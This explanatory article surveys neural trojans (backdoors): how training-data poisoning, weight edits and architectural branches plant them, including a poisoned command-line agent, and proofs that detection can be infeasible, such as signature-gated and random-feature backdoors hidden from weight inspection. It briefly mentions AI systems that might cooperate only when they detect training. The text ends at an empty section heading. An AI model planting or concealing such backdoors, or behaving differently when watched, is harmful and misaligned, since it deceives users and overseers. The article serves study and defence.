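# Why neural trojans are hard to detect: hidden triggers, limited access and no clean model to compare against

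## What a neural trojan is and what its would-be finder has to work with

A neural trojan is a hidden behaviour someone has planted in a neural network, the type of machine-learning model used to classify images, recognise speech and generate text. The network works normally on almost every input. When an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, the network does something the attacker chose beforehand, called the payload. A trigger can be a patch on an image, a distortion of the whole picture, a phrase or a topic. Many researchers call neural trojans "backdoors".

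The threat arises because few organisations train their own models from scratch. Most buy them, download them or rent access. A network consists of an architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and weights (the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts). Individual weights have no meaning that a reader could look up, so a recipient cannot search the network for a trojan the way a programmer searches source code for a suspicious command.

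Research on neural trojans in its present form dates from 2017. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) took the name from hardware security, and *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) supplied the example that most later work starts from, a road-sign classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign has a sticker on it.

### The stop sign

Gu and colleagues trained a standard road-sign detection network on a dataset of 8,612 US traffic images to find signs and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They added images of stop signs bearing a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to the training data, and labeled those signs "speed limit". The yellow square is the trigger, the wrong answer is the payload, and "speed limit" is the target label, the class the trojaned network assigns to triggered inputs.

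Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and here it was 90.3%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and it was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. With a picture of a flower as the trigger, the attack success rate was 93.7% and clean accuracy was 90.2%, slightly above the honestly trained network's. The network also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

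The averages conceal something. Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% in the network with the yellow-square trojan, and to 76.3% in another whose trigger was a picture of a bomb. A user who broke the results down by class, and who owned an honest network for comparison, would have had some grounds for suspicion. But the user in this scenario has no honest network, as the formal statement of the attack makes clear. Let F be the network that the user receives and F* the one that honest training would have produced. The user measures accuracy A on a held-out validation set D and accepts the network if the result reaches a threshold a*. The attacker therefore wants

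A(F, D) ≥ a*

and, for every input x that carries the trigger,

F(x) ≠ F*(x).

The user can check the accuracy but not the disagreement with F*, because nobody ever trained F*.

Liu and colleagues describe the same difficulty by comparing neural trojans with hardware trojans, which are malicious changes to a circuit that make it malfunction under rare conditions. Both kinds are dormant for nearly all inputs, but neural trojans are harder to detect for two reasons. Neural networks make occasional mistakes in normal use, so a wrong answer is not in itself a sign of tampering. There is also no equivalent of the "golden chip", a trusted chip to compare with the suspect one, because a buyer able to build a trusted network would not have needed to buy one.

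Their example was a face-recognition system for a locked building that the vendor has secretly trained to admit a spy. The buyer tests the system on the faces of people who are supposed to get in. The spy's face is not among them, so the test never sets off the trojan.

The definition of a trojan refers to how the behaviour got into the network, but an examiner sees only the behaviour. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, that a network which keeps misclassifying one category may contain a trojan or may simply have been trained poorly. Adversarial examples, inputs optimised to fool an untampered network, can also cause errors that look much like a trojan's from outside.

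### How a trojan gets in

Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, distinguish three points of entry: the training data, the weights and the architecture.

Poisoning the data means slipping in examples that pair the trigger with the payload, so that the model learns the association alongside its intended task. Very few examples can be enough. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents in the training data reliably made language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, whatever their size, but 100 documents did not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

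Gibberish is an easy payload to teach. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a harder one, in which a model that operates a computer's command line runs a malicious command. They poisoned 0.1% of the training text of a 4-billion-parameter model. When the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure was 10.5%. With that rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, it was 1.4%, from a single training run. So the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish may not be enough for every payload. At the other extreme, *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one poisoned example can be enough for certain simple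 models, though the proof does not address whether anyone would notice that example.

An attacker who holds the trained model can edit its weights directly instead of poisoning the training data. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) reports success rates above 96% for this attack across four datasets and four architectures.

Altering the architecture means building the hidden behaviour into the wiring of the network, for instance as an extra branch that stays inactive until the trigger appears. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) demonstrated that such a trojan can survive retraining from scratch on a completely new dataset. Where a published design exists, a program can compare the network's definition with it line by line. Reese and colleagues left architectural trojans out of their tests on the ground that a recipient can make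 this comparison. A person reading an unfamiliar design has a much harder job, and Childress and colleagues cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted branch.

An attacker who edits a model's weights or wiring needs access to the model, but one who poisons its training data may only need to publish web pages that a developer later collects. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, every training stage after the first was clean, and the trojan survived them all. A supplier can therefore deliver a trojaned model without knowing it, so confirming that the supplier is honest does not rule out a trojan.

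### What "detection" can mean

People use the word "detection" for deciding whether a suspect model contains a trojan, for recovering the trigger, and for flagging triggered inputs while the model is in use. Wang, Yao and colleagues listed these as separate goals in *Neural Cleanse*, an early defence for image classifiers, and succeeding at one does not mean succeeding at the others.

Weight analysis judges a model by looking for statistical traces of a trojan in its weights. It can give a suspicion score without any hint of what the trigger might be. The owner of the road-sign network would learn that something is probably wrong, but not that yellow squares are the problem. Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that would act as a trigger. If it succeeds, anyone can check the result by adding the pattern to a few inputs. If it fails, the model may be clean, or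 the search may have looked for the wrong sort of pattern.

A run-time filter doesn't require deciding whether the model has a trojan, but it has to examine every input, and it can detect an attack only when a triggered input arrives. It can also raise many false alarms. The best filter that Liu and colleagues tried caught 99.8% of triggered inputs but wrongly flagged 12.2% of legitimate ones, which would mean 1,220 false alarms a day for a system receiving 10,000 legitimate inputs daily. The test was also fairly easy, since the triggers were printed digits in a stream of handwritten digits.

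A detector's results should include both its detection rate and its false positive rate, which is the share of clean inputs or clean models that it wrongly flags. When detectors judge whole models, researchers mostly report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

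TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises a detector by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. A detector that calls a clean model 90% likely to be trojaned gets a penalty of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, and one that is fully certain of the same mistake gets an infinite penalty. According to Reese and colleagues, teams responded by spending much of their time adjusting their probabilities and clipping the extremes, and the programme switched to AUC to reward distinguishing trojaned models from clean ones. But AUC measures how well a detector ranks a collection of models. Someone with a single suspect model needs a threshold above which to reject it, and a high AUC does not provide one.

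### What the finder holds

How hard each of these jobs is depends on what the examiner can access. The most basic difference is between black-box access, where the examiner can only send inputs and see outputs, and white-box access, where the examiner can read the architecture and weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "grey-box" for the range between them, where the examiner can see, for example, some internal activity or the probabilities behind each output. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

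The meanings of these terms vary somewhat. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access as having the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system but not its weights, which is the typical position of a company that runs someone else's model. Such logs can help reconstruct an attack, but they contain no trace of a trojan that has not yet fired.

Apart from access to the model, four things make a difference:

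- Clean samples are inputs without the trigger, preferably with correct answers attached. Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has some, and their method cannot run without them.
- Training data would let the examiner look for the poisoned examples themselves. TrojAI assumed that the examiner lacks it, because buyers of finished models usually do.
- A reference model is one known to be clean and similar enough to the suspect for differences to be informative. Similarity is the difficulty. Two honest networks that start training from different random numbers end up with very different weights.
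- Knowledge of the trigger's form tells the examiner where to search. Lacking it, a search has to assume something, and the assumption can be wrong.

The stop sign shows how easily that last problem arises. Wang and colleagues' basic definition of a backdoor is something that pushes arbitrary inputs into one target label, but the yellow square works only on stop signs. They treat such restricted triggers as a variant and adapt their method to find them, but they had to think of the restriction first. TrojAI's test models included triggers that worked only on one class, only in one part of the image or only in one colour, and others that tinted the entire picture.

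Three common kinds of examiner hold quite different combinations of these resources. The entries below are typical cases, and individual contracts vary.

| | Model buyer | API customer | Model hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | White-box | Black-box, plus its own logs | White-box |
| Clean samples | Usually a validation set of its own | Its own data, at a price per query | Few, since each model has a different task |
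| Training data | Seldom | No | Only if the uploader shares it |
| Reference model | Seldom | No | Sometimes the public model that an upload derives from |
| Models to examine | One or a few | One, which the provider may replace | Millions |

An API customer, who reaches the model only through a provider's interface, is in the worst position to find a trojan. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), black-box evaluations are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors, while white-box methods often catch what they miss but require a lot of computing power for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also calls black-box methods unreliable for this purpose, but it relies on the 2024 audit paper and so adds little independent evidence. Access to the weights doesn't guarantee success either, since cryptographers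 have constructed trojans that stay hidden even from someone who reads every weight.

A hub, a public site from which people download models, has the weights but must check a very large number of models. Childress and colleagues report that one commercial scanner went through about 4.47 million model versions on the hub Hugging Face in its first six months, or about one every three and a half seconds. That pace favours quick checks over long searches for a trigger. False positives also become the most common error. Suppose one model in a thousand is trojaned, and a detector catches 90% of trojaned models but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it would find 90 of the 100 trojans and flag 4,995 clean models, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.

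### Why ordinary testing fails

Developers already test models thoroughly before use, and this finds ordinary faults because they show up on a reasonable share of ordinary inputs. It is unlikely to find a trojan, because the attacker picks a trigger that such inputs almost never contain. If a million test inputs produce no failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million, but only for inputs like those in the test. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues placed their trigger in the bottom right corner of the image after verifying that this corner was always dark in the normal data, so no number of normal digits would have revealed it.

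A tester might then try to guess the trigger. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the trigger is a sequence of four, there are 50,000⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁸, possible triggers. Trying them all at a million tests per second would take about 200,000 years. For a five-token trigger, it would take about ten billion years.

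A smarter search could do better than blind guessing if near misses gave some sign that they were close. Souly and colleagues tested this with a trojan that makes a model switch from English to German. When they gave the model phrases that resembled the trigger without matching it, it continued in English almost as reliably as it did with no trigger. A tester who has three of the four tokens right may therefore see nothing unusual in the output.

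Image triggers can vary more and still work. A four-by-four-pixel patch in full colour can take about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ forms, but the road-sign network reacted to a photographed Post-it note that cannot have matched its training stickers pixel for pixel. A tester therefore has to tell apart fewer patterns than the raw count, though nobody outside the attack knows how many fewer.

Even a test set that happens to include the trigger may not expose the trojan either. Of 1,000 ordinary road signs, the clean network would misread about 100 and the trojaned one about 107, a difference well within chance variation for a test that size. A stop sign with a yellow sticker would add just one more error. Capability tests are no better at exposing trojans in language models. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks after initial training, against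 58.3% for the clean model.

The file-path trigger in that experiment is a partial exception to the arithmetic, because it is a whole family of ordinary strings and worked equally well on paths that were absent from the poisoned documents. A tester who included such paths and ran each prompt 32 times would have seen the malicious command on most of those prompts. But the tester would have had to think of that company's name, out of all the names, topics and formats that a user might mention. On ordinary command-line prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models never produced the command.

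## Proofs that no single detector works against every attacker

The tester in the last example could find the trojan only by guessing the right company name. A universal detector, which would work for any trigger, would make guessing unnecessary. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no such detector can exist unless the data have very few possible values. They treated detection as a statistical test of whether a set of training data came entirely from an honest source or partly from an attacker.

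### Detection as a statistical test

Let P0 be the distribution of clean training examples, labels included, and Pb the distribution of the attacker's poisoned examples. In the clean case, all N training examples come from P0. In the poisoned case, each example comes from Pb with probability γ, the poisoned fraction, and from P0 otherwise. Someone then trains a model on the data in the standard way. The two cases are equally likely, and the detector's error is its probability of giving the wrong verdict, so guessing has an error of 1/2.

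Pichler and colleagues compare four detectors, each with more information than the one before:

- the trained model and some extra clean examples, which is roughly the position of a model buyer
- the training set and the extra clean examples
- the training set and an exact description of P0
- the training set and exact descriptions of both P0 and Pb

A detector with the training set can train the model, and one with P0 can generate clean examples. So if a task is impossible for one detector on this list, it is also impossible for every detector above it, including the buyer.

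The proofs measure how different two distributions are by their total variation distance (TV), which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. If 95% of poisoned examples contain a yellow sticker and 5% of clean ones do, the distance is at least 0.9. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For the detector that knows both P0 and Pb, Pichler and colleagues prove that

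error ≥ 1/2 − (γN/2) · TV(P0, Pb).

The product γN is the expected number of poisoned examples. If the attacker plants one on average, and the distance is 0.2, even this detector is wrong at least 40% of the time. But the limit quickly weakens as the number of poisoned examples grows. For the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, the right-hand side is negative at any distance above 0.004, so the formula no longer limits the detector's accuracy. This is because a detector that knows Pb knows the trigger and could search the documents for it.

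### How much data a universal detector needs

The result changes when the detector has the training set and P0 but doesn't know Pb. Suppose that the attacker's examples are very unlike clean ones, with a distance of at least 1 − β for some small β. Let |X| be the number of different examples that could exist, and α the error that the detector is allowed. Pichler and colleagues prove that a detector can achieve α against every such attacker only if

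N ≥ ln(2α)/2 + √[(ln 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) · ln(1/(2α))].

A larger training set helps the detector here because it contains more evidence. If X is infinite, no amount of evidence is enough, because every detector does no better than random guessing against some combination of clean data and attacker.

The bound does not depend on the number of extra clean examples, because it already applies to a detector that knows the clean distribution exactly but lacks information about the attacker. A buyer who collects ten times as many validation images is therefore no safer against the worst case.

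With α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, a table with twenty yes-or-no columns has |X| = 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and β|X| is about 104,858. The square root is 410.8 and the first term is −0.8, so N must be at least 410. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible values, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, which raises the bound to roughly 4 × 10⁹⁴³. Pichler and colleagues list 10⁹⁴² for images of this size because they use β = 0.001, which lowers the result by a factor of ten. MNIST, the standard collection of such images, has 60,000 training examples. Of the datasets they list, only Iris, a table of 150 flowers, is large enough to meet its bound.

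The square root comes from the same reasoning as the birthday problem. In the proof, every possible example is equally likely in clean data, and the attacker secretly picks a tenth of them and draws poisoned examples only from those. Each poisoned example looks ordinary by itself, so the only clue is that examples start to repeat. With about 105,000 to draw from, repeats are rare until the attacker has drawn several hundred.

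The worst case in this construction is far from real data. If all images and labels are equally likely, the images are random noise and a classifier has nothing to learn. The definition also doesn't require the resulting model to misbehave. The figure of 10⁹⁴³ means that a guarantee covering every conceivable dataset and attacker is infeasible, but it is not an estimate of how many handwritten digits a detector needs in practice.

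Pichler and colleagues give a small example of a working trojan. Points in a plane belong to two classes, and the detector checks whether the data look normal along one fixed direction. An attacker who knows that direction moves about half of the 150 points and flips their labels without changing the data's distribution along it. The classifier's boundary shifts, but the detector's test shows no significant change (p = 0.24). A test at right angles to the first would have caught this attack easily, since by the paper's figures the moved points are about seven standard deviations from where clean ones would be. A plane has only two independent directions to check, but an image has hundreds or thousands, so a detector that checks only a few leaves many others an attacker could use.

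Detection is possible when |X| is small enough. Pichler and colleagues prove that counting how often each example occurs will work, given enough data. With four yes-or-no columns, a tenth of the data poisoned and the same α and β, their formula guarantees success with about 91,000 examples. With twenty columns, the guarantee needs about 10¹⁵. These theorems therefore show only that the true requirement for twenty columns is between 410 and about 10¹⁵ examples.

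### Flagging a single input

Pichler and colleagues extend their bound to run-time filters, which judge individual inputs. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, reached a more hopeful result by restricting the attacker. They also concentrated on individual inputs, because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown in 2022 that a trojan can be undetectable to someone who examines only the model. Their setting is a game:

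1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an honest function f. The function answers 0 or 1 and belongs to some class F, such as all networks of a certain design.
2. A random draw from D fixes the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a trojaned function f* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on x* and differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
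4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the whole function and draw more inputs from D, and must say which pair it is.

The random draw in step 2 is essential. Suppose the attacker could see x* before choosing f, and F consisted of functions that answer 1 on exactly one input and 0 everywhere else. The attacker could make x* the special input of f and give f* a different special input chosen at random, in effect removing an existing trojan and calling the result trojaned. In both cases the defender would see a function with one random special input, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which case it was.

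With the random trigger in place, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence a defender can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and VC(F) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can separate three points in a plane into any two groups, provided the points are not in a row, but cannot do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. For linear classifiers with d input variables it is d + 1.

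The defender relearns the suspect function from its outputs, so no reference model is needed. The defender labels a sample of inputs with the suspect function and uses them to predict the answer on the input in question. If the sample is small enough, it probably contains no input on which f and f* disagree, so the prediction reflects the clean function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and reports a trojan if the vote contradicts the suspect function's answer.

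The sample must also be large enough to learn from, and a more flexible class needs a larger one, which is where the product of VC(F) and ε comes from. The constants in the proof give a confidence of at least about 1 − 15 · VC(F) · ε. For a linear classifier with 20 input features, this lower bound is 99.7% if the trojan affects one input in 100,000 and 68.5% if it affects one in 1,000. At one in 100, the formula guarantees nothing better than guessing.

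So rarer trojans are easier to catch in this game, unlike in ordinary testing. The defender already has the suspicious input, and it helps that other inputs lack the trigger. The guarantee is much weaker for large networks, because VC dimension grows with the number of weights. With a VC dimension of a billion, the guarantee would cover only trojans that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

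The learning method behind the theorem takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also asked what a defender can do in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If a fast algorithm can learn a class of functions from random examples, a fast defence exists for that class. But for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, they prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that no fast defence does meaningfully better than guessing. The attacker in that proof changes the answer on just one of 2ⁿ inputs and scrambles the circuit to hide the change. A defender with unlimited time would almost certainly catch this trojan, because ε is so small.

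Some defences need no learning. A decision tree reaches its answer by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. If all inputs are equally likely, a change that affects very few of them has to involve a long series of tests. The defender can therefore count the tests applied to the suspicious input. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million goes through 30 tests or more. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences that examine how other kinds of model work, but they also give a logical formula in which a trojan causes no comparably unusual step.

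How well the game matches a real attack depends mostly on whether the trigger is random. Gu and colleagues chose their trigger, a yellow square, rather than drawing it at random. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which studies a related game, points out that Christiano and colleagues' rules favour the attacker in the choice of D and the defender in the choice of trigger. Christiano and colleagues were interested in AI systems that might learn to cooperate only when they detect signs of being in training, and they acknowledge that nothing makes the trigger random in that case either.

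### What the attacker pays in clean accuracy

A real attacker also has to preserve the model's accuracy on clean inputs, a constraint that Pichler and colleagues left out of their definition. If planting a trojan always reduced that accuracy noticeably, a careful buyer could test for any trojan by measuring accuracy. Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the reduction is usually tiny.

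*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026), a paper on classifiers of molecules, gives the simplest argument. If a trojan changes only the answers to triggered inputs, it can raise the clean error by at most the probability that the trigger occurs naturally in an example from outside the target class. If that happens once in 10,000 examples, the error rises by at most 0.01 percentage points. A buyer would need about 35 million test examples to measure the accuracy of a 90%-accurate model that precisely, and would still have to know what the accuracy would have been without the trojan.

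That argument assumes an ideal trojan without showing that training will produce one. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed the training of a single artificial neuron on two classes of data with bell-shaped distributions. They found that the loss of clean accuracy is proportional to the square of the poisoned fraction, so a tenth of the poison causes about a hundredth of the loss. To first order, the poison shifts the two classes by opposite amounts, which cancel in the average. A breakdown by class might still show the shifts, as it did for Gu and colleagues' speed-limit signs.

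In this model the attacker faces other limits. The attack success rate cannot reach 100%, though its ceiling is still 99.4% when clean accuracy is 97.7%. An attacker who poisons fewer examples also needs a stronger, more visible trigger. Poisoning a hundredth as many examples requires a trigger ten times as strong in a linear model, but only about three times as strong in a model that learns its own features, as neural networks do. Seddik and Seddik conclude that audits based on linear models can underestimate the danger.

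A stronger trigger in training may even hide the attack better. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) prove for certain linear models that clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger, because strongly marked examples are easy to fit and interfere less with the rest. But if the trigger used later has a fixed strength, such as a sticker of a given size, attack success peaks and then falls as the training trigger gets stronger. They saw the same pattern in ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on two classes of photographs with 5% of the data poisoned.

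A trojan can also leave a model's performance on clean data completely unchanged. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* proves this for linear models when the trigger lies in a direction along which clean data never vary, like the always-dark corner of the digit images in Gu and colleagues' experiment. In other cases the effect on performance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of the training set. The paper also cites an earlier proof that a trojan requires spare memorisation capacity, meaning that the model can learn more than its task demands, and large networks generally have plenty of this capacity.

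Most of these proofs concern models far simpler than the ones people download, so they don't establish how much a trojan would reduce a large language model's performance. But their predictions are consistent with Hu and colleagues' results, in which poisoned and clean models had nearly equal benchmark scores.

### What a working detector assumes

Pichler and colleagues accept that published detectors succeed in particular settings, but argue that each one must rely on some assumption about the attacker or the data, whether or not its designers state it. *Neural Cleanse*, for example, looks for an unusually small pattern that pushes inputs into one label. Christiano and colleagues' voting defence assumes that the attacker didn't choose the trigger. Pichler and colleagues want designers to test such assumptions against an attacker who knows the detector before choosing an attack. They also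 complain that almost all published defences were tried only on trojaned models, which leaves their false positive rates unknown.

Some detectors rely on the assumption that a trojan makes the model unusually sensitive to changes in one direction of the input, but this assumption can fail. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) proves that poisoning creates such a spike in sensitivity in a simplified model of wide networks. It also finds that the spike can vanish while the trojan keeps working, when the model represents triggered inputs almost identically to the poisoned training examples. In experiments with image networks, attacks became effective at lower fractions of poisoned data than those at which the spike became visible. Penalising sensitivity during training weakened the trojans but always reduced accuracy on test data.

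Other proofs show what a defender can gain from a suitable assumption. According to the thesis *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), training a model to resist small changes to its inputs can reveal poisoned data if there are enough poisoned examples and certain other conditions hold. If the training reveals nothing, the resulting classifier is still robust to the trojan. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) studies how to remove a trojan without detecting it first, and shows that no method can be more efficient than retraining on every distribution of data. To do better than retraining, the defender therefore has to know something about the data, even if they know nothing about the attacker.

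Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, assumes that the attacker's secret enters the model only through the labels of poisoned training data. Christiano and colleagues' attacker could choose any function in the class, but Kaneko's can plant only what a model can learn from examples during training. A defender with as many labeled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used can therefore learn to recognise the trigger equally well by running the same training procedure. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no trojan that worked for the attacker but resisted reconstruction. The result concerns reconstructing a trigger, not discovering that a trojan exists. It also requires triggered inputs, which the recipient of a suspect model normally doesn't have until the trojan has been used.

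## Proofs that a trojan can be hidden even from someone who reads the weights

Kaneko's argument covers attackers who influence a model only through the labels of its training data. A company that trains the model for a customer has much more freedom. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such a company can plant a trojan that no efficient test will reveal. For certain simple networks, this is true even if the customer reads every weight.

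"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or rejects each loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests it on data the firm has not seen and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The firm can then sell this service to people the bank would otherwise turn down. Unlike the yellow square on the stop sign, the alteration can be different for every application.

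### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a classifier. Honest training produces a classifier h. The attacker's procedure produces a classifier h̃ together with a key, and anyone who has the key can turn an input x into a nearby input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The trojan is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

|Pr[T(h) = "trojaned"] − Pr[T(h̃) = "trojaned"]|

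is negligibly small. "Efficient" again means polynomial time. The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on T's access to the classifier, and in Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box constructions T may have the training data as well.

This standard is demanding because an efficient test may include running the honest training procedure. An examiner who trains a thousand clean networks of the same kind and compares them all with the suspect network still does no better than guessing. But unlike the defender in Christiano and colleagues' game, the examiner never sees a suspicious input.

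Goldwasser and colleagues point out that undetectable trojans would make it harder to certify that a classifier is safe. Even if a training method always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, an undetectable trojan for that method would mean that no efficient test could distinguish those classifiers from ones in which every input has an adversarial example.

### A trojan behind a digital signature

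The black-box construction works for any classifier. It relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update comes from them. The attacker generates a secret signing key, which can produce a signature for any message, and a verification key, which lets anyone check a signature but doesn't help them make one.

The attacker treats each input as a message followed by a possible signature. In a greyscale photograph, the signature could occupy the last bit of each pixel, where it changes the brightness by at most one step out of 256. The attacker adds a circuit that runs alongside the original classifier and checks the signature. The circuit replaces the classifier's answer with the attacker's only if the signature is valid.

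Ordinary inputs practically never pass the check. If each message has one valid 256-bit signature, a random string will match it about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts. Any search that did better than random guessing would amount to forging signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore prove that no efficient examiner can find an input on which the trojaned and original classifiers differ, even if the examiner can query both. Having the original model to compare against thus doesn't help an examiner with only black-box access.

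The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them, so this is about as safe as a hardness assumption can be.

The construction does not hide the checking circuit from someone who reads the weights. An examiner who recognises the circuit can conclude that the model has a trojan but cannot demonstrate it by producing a triggered input, because that would require forging a signature. The bank cannot make a new triggered input even after collecting many of the attacker's own, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

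A customer might retrain the model a little to try to erase any trojan. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can prevent this by modifying any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent (the standard training method) leaves its weights unchanged. A customer who tried to retrain such a network would probably become suspicious, though, because retraining would have no effect.

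*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) implemented the signature construction for image classification. The attack worked, but checking the signatures took a lot of computation. A slow response could be a clue in practice, although the formal definition covers only the model's answers, not how long they take.

### Tampering with the random numbers

An attacker who wants to deceive a white-box examiner cannot simply add a circuit, because every weight has to look like the product of honest training. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for random Fourier features, a training method from 2007 that produces networks with one hidden layer. The method draws the hidden layer's weights at random, leaves them unchanged, and trains only the output layer. The resulting classifier is

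h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

Each gᵢ is a list of random weights drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight in gᵢ. Each bᵢ is a random shift, and the wᵢ are the trained output weights.

The attacker chooses a secret vector s and then draws the gᵢ so that every ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5 or −1.5. Adding s to an input shifts each cosine by a whole number of turns plus half a turn. The full turns make no difference, and the half turn reverses the cosine's sign. Every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the classifier's answer, whatever the trained weights are. The attacker can do everything else honestly, using exactly the data and training procedure the customer asked for.

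The random weights bunch together in thin parallel layers along the direction of s, a pattern researchers call "Gaussian pancakes". They look ordinary in all perpendicular directions. Someone who knew s would see the layers at once. The hardness assumption is that, in high dimensions, no efficient algorithm can detect the layers without knowing s. Detecting them without s is a problem called continuous learning with errors. An efficient solution would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that finding these vectors is infeasible even for quantum computers, and they have based new encryption methods on that difficulty.

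A related construction covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive ones unchanged. The random weights vary slightly more than they should along a secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Detecting this extra variation is a problem known as sparse PCA, and the construction relies on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can solve it. The evidence for that assumption comes from another problem that computer scientists believe to be hard, detecting a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random graph.

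The random-feature trojan is easier to steal than the signature trojan. The attacker adds the same vector to every input they alter, so anyone who obtains both the original and altered versions of an input can subtract the original to recover the key. The construction also depends on a hidden layer that training leaves unchanged. Most networks in use start from random weights, but training then adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a trojan in the starting weights could survive this training and remain undetectable.

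Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the trojan with standard scientific software. Their main test model had 64 inputs and 1,200 random features, and the key altered ten inputs. The trojaned model's accuracy on clean data was 68.8%, against 68.4% for an honestly trained model. The key initially flipped 86.9% of answers, and 99.8% after a change of parameters. Six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the models' behaviour, found no significant difference between trojaned and honest models.

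The experiment shows that the trojan is easy to build, but it is weak evidence that the trojan is hard to find, because none of the six tests searched for layers along an unknown direction. Collins and colleagues also acknowledge that the hardness proofs describe what happens as the number of dimensions grows, and that nothing shows their models, which had at most 128 inputs, are large enough for the proofs to apply. They add that a customer who keeps records might notice the same alteration recurring in otherwise unrelated inputs, a clue not covered by the definition of undetectability, which concerns only the model.

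### Hiding a trojan in an obfuscated model

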